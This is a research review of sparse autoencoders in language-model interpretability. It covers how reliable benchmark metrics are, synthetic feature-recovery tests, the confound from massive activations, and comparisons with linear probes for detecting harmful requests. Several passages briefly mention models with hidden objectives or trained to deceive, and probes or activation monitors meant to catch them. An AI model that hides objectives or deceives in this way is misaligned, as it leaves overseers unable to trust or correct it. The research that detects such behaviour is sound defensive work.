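| Metric | Typical score | Smallest reliable difference | Signal-to-noise ratio | Correlation with true feature recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 4.2 | +0.70 |
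| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | 1.8 | not testable |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 | 2.6 | not testable |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | 3.5–3.9 | +0.65 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.04 | 1.1–1.6 | −0.03 |

The first two columns of numbers come from scoring one Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds. If two SAEs are scored once each, a gap smaller than the "smallest reliable difference" could easily be due to chance. For TPP, that threshold is larger than the score itself. This is also true with 20 ablated latents, the setting Karvonen and colleagues used for their main results.

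To calculate the signal-to-noise ratio, Chanin trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at two sparsity levels each, then divided each metric's spread across the four SAEs by its fluctuation from one training checkpoint to the next. Plain reconstruction error had a ratio of 14.2, far above any metric in the table. The best alternative was sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. It had a ratio between 5.4 and 6.6, and its smallest reliable difference with one latent was 0.004.

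Researchers often need to compare SAEs that are much more alike than these four. Chanin therefore trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many prefixes each training step used, with three runs of each. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants: four measures of reconstruction, two settings of sae-probes, and RAVEL. On SAEBench's original single-latent probing, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs. A small gain on such a metric in a single run may be noise.

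A more basic problem with SCR and TPP is that their scores can fall during training, as if training made the SAE worse. With 50 or more ablated latents, both scores fell for all four of the original SAEs. With 10, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin recommends using neither metric. Dropping them removes two of Matryoshka's five wins and weakens the evidence for the "balance" Matryoshka SAEs described earlier, since these were the two ablation tests that unexpectedly favoured different weights.

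The audit left out unlearning, which requires chat models, and absorption, which measures one fault rather than overall quality. Absorption scores have therefore not had the same scrutiny.

### Tests with known features

Researchers can check an SAE against the true features when the data is synthetic. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations, each the sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all explained about 71% of the variance. However, TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

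This is strong evidence that good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features, but the recovery rates may not carry over to language models because the setup is very crowded. With 20 features of length 1 active in 100 dimensions, chance overlaps give an absent feature a typical reading of √(20/100), or about 0.45, compared with 1 for a feature that is present. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the same 20 features would give about 0.09. Crowding can't fully explain the recovery rates, because when all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them while the other three designs recovered almost none. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where its frozen versions again scored close to the trained one.

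*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are far more common than others, some tend to occur together, and 10,880 of them form trees in which a child can be active only when its parent is. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the language model has features.

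Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best despite poor reconstruction, the same pattern as in SAEBench. But when the researchers treated each latent as a detector for its closest true feature, the best average F1 score was only about 0.88. All the features here are directions by construction, so the SAEs' errors can't be explained by features that aren't directions. Matryoshka training is designed for hierarchies, so the ranking may partly reflect the arrangement of these features in trees, and nobody knows how hierarchical a real model's features are.

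Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed activations best but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, the variance explained by these SAEs rose while their feature recovery fell. Their more flexible encoder was using chance overlaps between features to fit the activations.

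Korznikov and colleagues also ran SynthSAEBench and got a different ranking, with TopK first and Matryoshka last of four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not tested TopK. On a measure of feature recovery, Matryoshka was slightly behind BatchTopK at an L0 of 20 (0.309 against 0.322). The gap was larger at an L0 of 100 (0.375 against 0.489), but that L0 is about three times the true number of active features and outside the range of 15 to 45 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested. The two studies also used different training settings and recovery measures, so it is not yet clear that Matryoshka has an advantage on this benchmark.

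Chanin's audit used the same synthetic data and 35 trained SAEs to check the metrics. Sparse probing tracked feature recovery fairly well, but with 16 latents nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on detecting single features, so the scores couldn't identify the best ones. SCR's correlation with feature recovery was +0.65 when it used 10 latents and −0.64 when it used 500. Even with 10 latents, a perfect SAE built from the true features had a lower SCR score than 11 of the trained SAEs.

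### When 99.96% explained hides a 33% failure

Variance explained can also mislead because of massive activations, which are extremely large values that many language models produce in a few dimensions at a few tokens. They can put nearly all of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score even if it does badly on everything else.

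Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the two parts. If *w* is the share of variance along the main direction, then

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{main}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

where each *U* is the unexplained fraction of the variance in that part. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the main direction holds about 99.9% of the variance, and the SAEs reconstruct it almost perfectly. They leave 33.0% of the remaining variance unexplained, but that remainder is only about 1/890 of the total. The overall unexplained share is therefore 33.0% ÷ 890, or about 0.04%, and the SAEs report 99.96% of variance explained. An SAE that captured nothing outside the main direction would still report about 99.89%.

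The same direction distorts attempts to find a model's most important latents by ablation. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 latents that did the most damage when ablated had no match in an SAE trained from a different random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Many combinations of latents can rebuild the main direction, and each training run finds a different one. Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents that recurred between runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, and in Qwen-2.5-7B the reconstruction error outside the main direction fell by 33.9%.

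Gemma-2-2B, the main model in SAEBench, is much less affected. Its main direction holds 78% of the variance, so the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 4.6 times the overall unexplained share.

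## Whether sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods

Benchmark scores are a weak guide to whether SAEs find a model's own features, so some researchers have tested SAEs on jobs that people already do by other means. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope, published discouraging results from one such test and announced that it would put less effort into SAE research. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who wrote the post, argue roughly as follows:

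1. If an SAE's latents matched the concepts a model uses, a probe limited to a few latents would rely on the concepts that matter and ignore coincidences in its training data. It should therefore work well on new kinds of data.
2. In their experiment, such probes did worse on new kinds of data than an ordinary linear probe.
3. Other studies had also found little benefit from SAEs in probing, steering and unlearning.
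4. SAEs are therefore unlikely to transform interpretability soon, and perhaps never will.

They also suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but still expected SAEs to be useful for some tasks, such as exploring a model's unexplained behaviour.

### Detecting harmful requests

The task was to detect when a user asks for help with something harmful, whether or not the model refuses. Smith and colleagues read activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The harmful test requests were disguised in ways not seen in training, and some of the harmless ones looked harmful.

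They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 out of distribution.

Probes on a single latent did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and were almost perfect on new examples of the same kind, but transferred less well to the out-of-distribution set. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The size of the shortfall is less clear, because they call the performance "distinctly worse" in their summary, but in their detailed results they describe a small remaining gap for probes with five or more latents.

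The SAEs may have done worse than the linear probe because they were trained on ordinary text rather than conversations. Finetuning them on chat data closed only about half the gap, and training new SAEs on chat data from scratch worked about as well as finetuning.

Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction discarded information that helps with unfamiliar requests. When the researchers trained a full linear probe on the reconstruction instead of the original activation, its score fell by only 0.002 on new examples of the familiar kind, but by 0.048 out of distribution. Finetuning reduced the out-of-distribution drop to 0.039. A limit on the number of latents can't explain the drop, because this probe could use every latent's contribution.

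### A wider test with stronger baselines

A single task might suit SAEs badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page and whether one sentence implies another. Two of the researchers also worked on the DeepMind post, so the studies are not fully independent. The main results come from Gemma-2-9B, and the core ones also held on Llama-3.1-8B.

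The researchers tested whether SAEs would help someone who already has good probing methods. The baselines were logistic regression (the usual linear probe), regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each task, the researchers picked the method that scored best on validation data and measured it on separate test data, both with and without SAE probes among the options.

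With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was the pick on 14 of the 113 tasks, yet the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had expected this, because sparse probes should help most when the training data are poor. They therefore made the conditions harder:

| Condition | Range tested | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
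| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to 50% of labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| New kinds of data | 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

One of the last eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The probes were trained on English sentences and tested on French ones. One latent, which an automated description labelled as mentions of living rooms, scored 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French, and did not fire on the French phrase. The label was accurate for the examples it was based on, but a reader would expect the latent to detect the concept, and it mainly detected the English words.

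Kantamneni and colleagues also examined an earlier Anthropic result in which SAE probes were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology. That study used each latent's maximum value across the prompt, whereas most probes read only the last token. On 60 of the new tasks, using these maximum values raised the SAE probes' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%. The rate fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole prompt, through a probe that learns which tokens to weight most, so more than half of the apparent wins depended on a weak baseline.

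SAEs also performed worse than alternatives on other tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues report that the SAE method worked less well than existing ones in an unlearning experiment by Farrell and colleagues (2024), which SAEBench later turned into a metric. On AxBench, a steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025), prompting the model worked better than turning up SAE latents. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did.

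### Whether a better SAE would have won

Smith and colleagues' results made them less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new kinds of data. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses. It may depend on the labellers' judgement, although it would then be surprising that a linear probe generalises so well. Alternatively, the concepts may be simple, but the SAE may have learned them badly, for example because of absorption, or missed some altogether.

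A sparse probe can also go wrong when the latents are good. In an early version of the data, only the harmless examples contained questions, so a latent for question marks separated the two groups well. If an SAE represents such coincidences as cleanly as it represents danger or violence, a sparse probe can rely on the coincidences instead. Smith and colleagues guess that several of these explanations are partly true. Better training might fix badly learned or missing concepts, but it would not help if harmful intent isn't a simple combination of the model's concepts.

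In the LessWrong comments on the post, Sam Marks, who had used SAEs to remove bias from classifiers, wrote that sparse probes might not generalise much better even with an SAE that broke activations into understandable parts and left nothing out. On this view, the experiment tests a general claim about interpretability, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. Marks would consider it a fair test if a person read the latents and decided which ones the classifier could use.

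A member of the DeepMind team replied that it would have been acceptable for the SAE to lose narrowly, but that a wide gap suggests it did not find the right concepts. The researcher also argued that if SAEs are justified on practical grounds, they need to help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent.

Marks's objection weakens the inference that latents are poor because sparse probes on them perform poorly. It applies less to the probe on the reconstruction, which had no sparsity limit and still lost accuracy. Anyone with labelled examples of harmful requests also still has no reason to use an SAE for this job, because they can train a linear probe that takes less compute and is more accurate. Another commenter suggested a test closer to what SAEs are for. A latent might capture how the model represents harm, which could differ slightly from the benchmark's definition,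 so researchers could check whether latents predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

The DeepMind experiment used JumpReLU SAEs without Matryoshka training, so absorption may have contributed to the result. Smith and colleagues cited Matryoshka SAEs as a recent encouraging sign. But when Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs, including Matryoshka, on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, newer designs tended to give only slightly better probes, and the trend was not statistically significant. There is little evidence so far that reducing absorption is enough to make SAE probes competitive.

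### Finding problems and concepts without labels

Unlike a linear probe, an SAE does not need labelled examples of a concept that someone has already thought of. SAEs have had their best results in work where this difference matters.

For example, Smith and colleagues noticed the fault in their data only because they could see what the question-mark latent responded to. They then removed the difference between the two groups before training the final probes. The SAE therefore contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score, since a probe trained on the original data would probably have learned to detect questions.

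Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where the AI text more often ended with a full stop. They first spotted it through an SAE latent that fires on punctuation, but they could also find it by running an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at where the probe responded most strongly. The SAE still had some advantages, because tools for labelling latents already exist and an SAE can offer several separate explanations, while a probe offers one direction.

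Their most favourable result for SAEs came from CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent that fires on ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels, and in many of these cases the label was wrong. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels, although native speakers in an earlier check had disagreed with only 13%. Logistic regression could also reveal the errors. But on the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. The single latent probably did best because it was not trained on the faulty labels. Over the whole test set, all three methods were about equally accurate.

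SAEs have also done well against other methods for generating hypotheses. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on text embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a passage) to suggest what distinguishes, for example, headlines that attract readers from those that don't. On real datasets, their method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the alternatives, which included methods that prompt a language model for hypotheses.

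The evidence from auditing is more mixed. Marks and colleagues ran an "auditing game" in which researchers tried to discover a model's hidden objective, using SAEs among other tools. Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, was a good baseline for the same task.

The results were similar for bias removal. Marks and colleagues reduced gender bias in a classifier of professions by having a person identify latents related to gender and ablate them, which required no examples labelled by gender. Other researchers then found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks concedes that the task was easier than it looked, but still thinks the approach could help where simple deletion wouldn't work. For instance, it may be hard to collect data that distinguish a model giving the answer it believes from one giving the answer it thinks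 the user believes. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

Sparse autoencoders did poorly at steering in earlier tests partly because of how researchers chose latents. A latent that fires on a concept doesn't necessarily make the model produce that concept when amplified. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) selected latents by their effect on the model's output. This improved steering two- to threefold and made it competitive with methods that need labelled examples.

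### Gemma Scope 2 and changed priorities

After the March 2025 post, the DeepMind team planned to compare models with one another and to study models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. It also continued to work on SAEs, and in December 2025 it released a much larger set for the Gemma 3 models, which have from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the work required storing about 110 petabytes of data. The developers used a version of the Matryoshka loss because it helps SAEs detect more useful concepts and fixes certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope.

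The stated reasons for the release fit the earlier argument, even though the release looks like a reversal. *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), cites a surge of work that uses SAEs to study how models carry out complex behaviour in several steps. Many of the new tools are transcoders, which resemble SAEs but reproduce what a layer computes instead of copying its input. This makes it easier to trace a computation from one layer to the next. The team hoped that others would use the release to investigate jailbreaks, hallucinations and other strange behaviour. It remained "less excited" about research into new SAE designs, and its list of open problems includes finding practical tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines.

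Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards practical work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring a model's activations for misbehaviour that its written reasoning doesn't reveal. Lindsey attributes the change to the growing need for such tools, so it isn't a judgement on SAEs.

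### Reading neurons instead

In 2026 the model's own neurons became another simple alternative to SAEs. If most neurons already have one main job, as Cammarata argues, researchers can study them directly, without the compute needed to train an SAE or the errors it introduces.

Some direct evidence supports this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) found that neurons were as sparse a basis as SAEs, and used them to trace the circuits behind a model's behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.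 SAE latents also did worse than trained classifiers in the DeepMind experiment. This suggests, as Marks's objection implies, that the gap comes partly from comparing units found without labels to a classifier built for the task.

Readable neurons don't necessarily make a model's computation easy to follow, because many neurons may matter at once. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model raised its loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That is an average of about 4,600 neurons in each of the largest model's 62 layers. The SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 are designed to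 have 10 to 150 active latents. The comparison is rough, because those SAEs don't have to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%, but it shows why a sparser description could still be useful.

Outside researchers have also urged caution about Cammarata's essay. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

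The new work also covers only part of what SAEs describe. Neurons sit inside particular layers, but the SAEs in the DeepMind experiment decompose the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The stream's individual dimensions have no special meaning, so it has no neurons to interpret. Shone and Dunlap can interpret what each neuron adds to the stream, but attention layers, which move information between tokens, add to it as well. Interpretable neurons also don't change the comparison with linear probes, since a probe finds its direction in the activations whether or not anyone can interpret the neurons.
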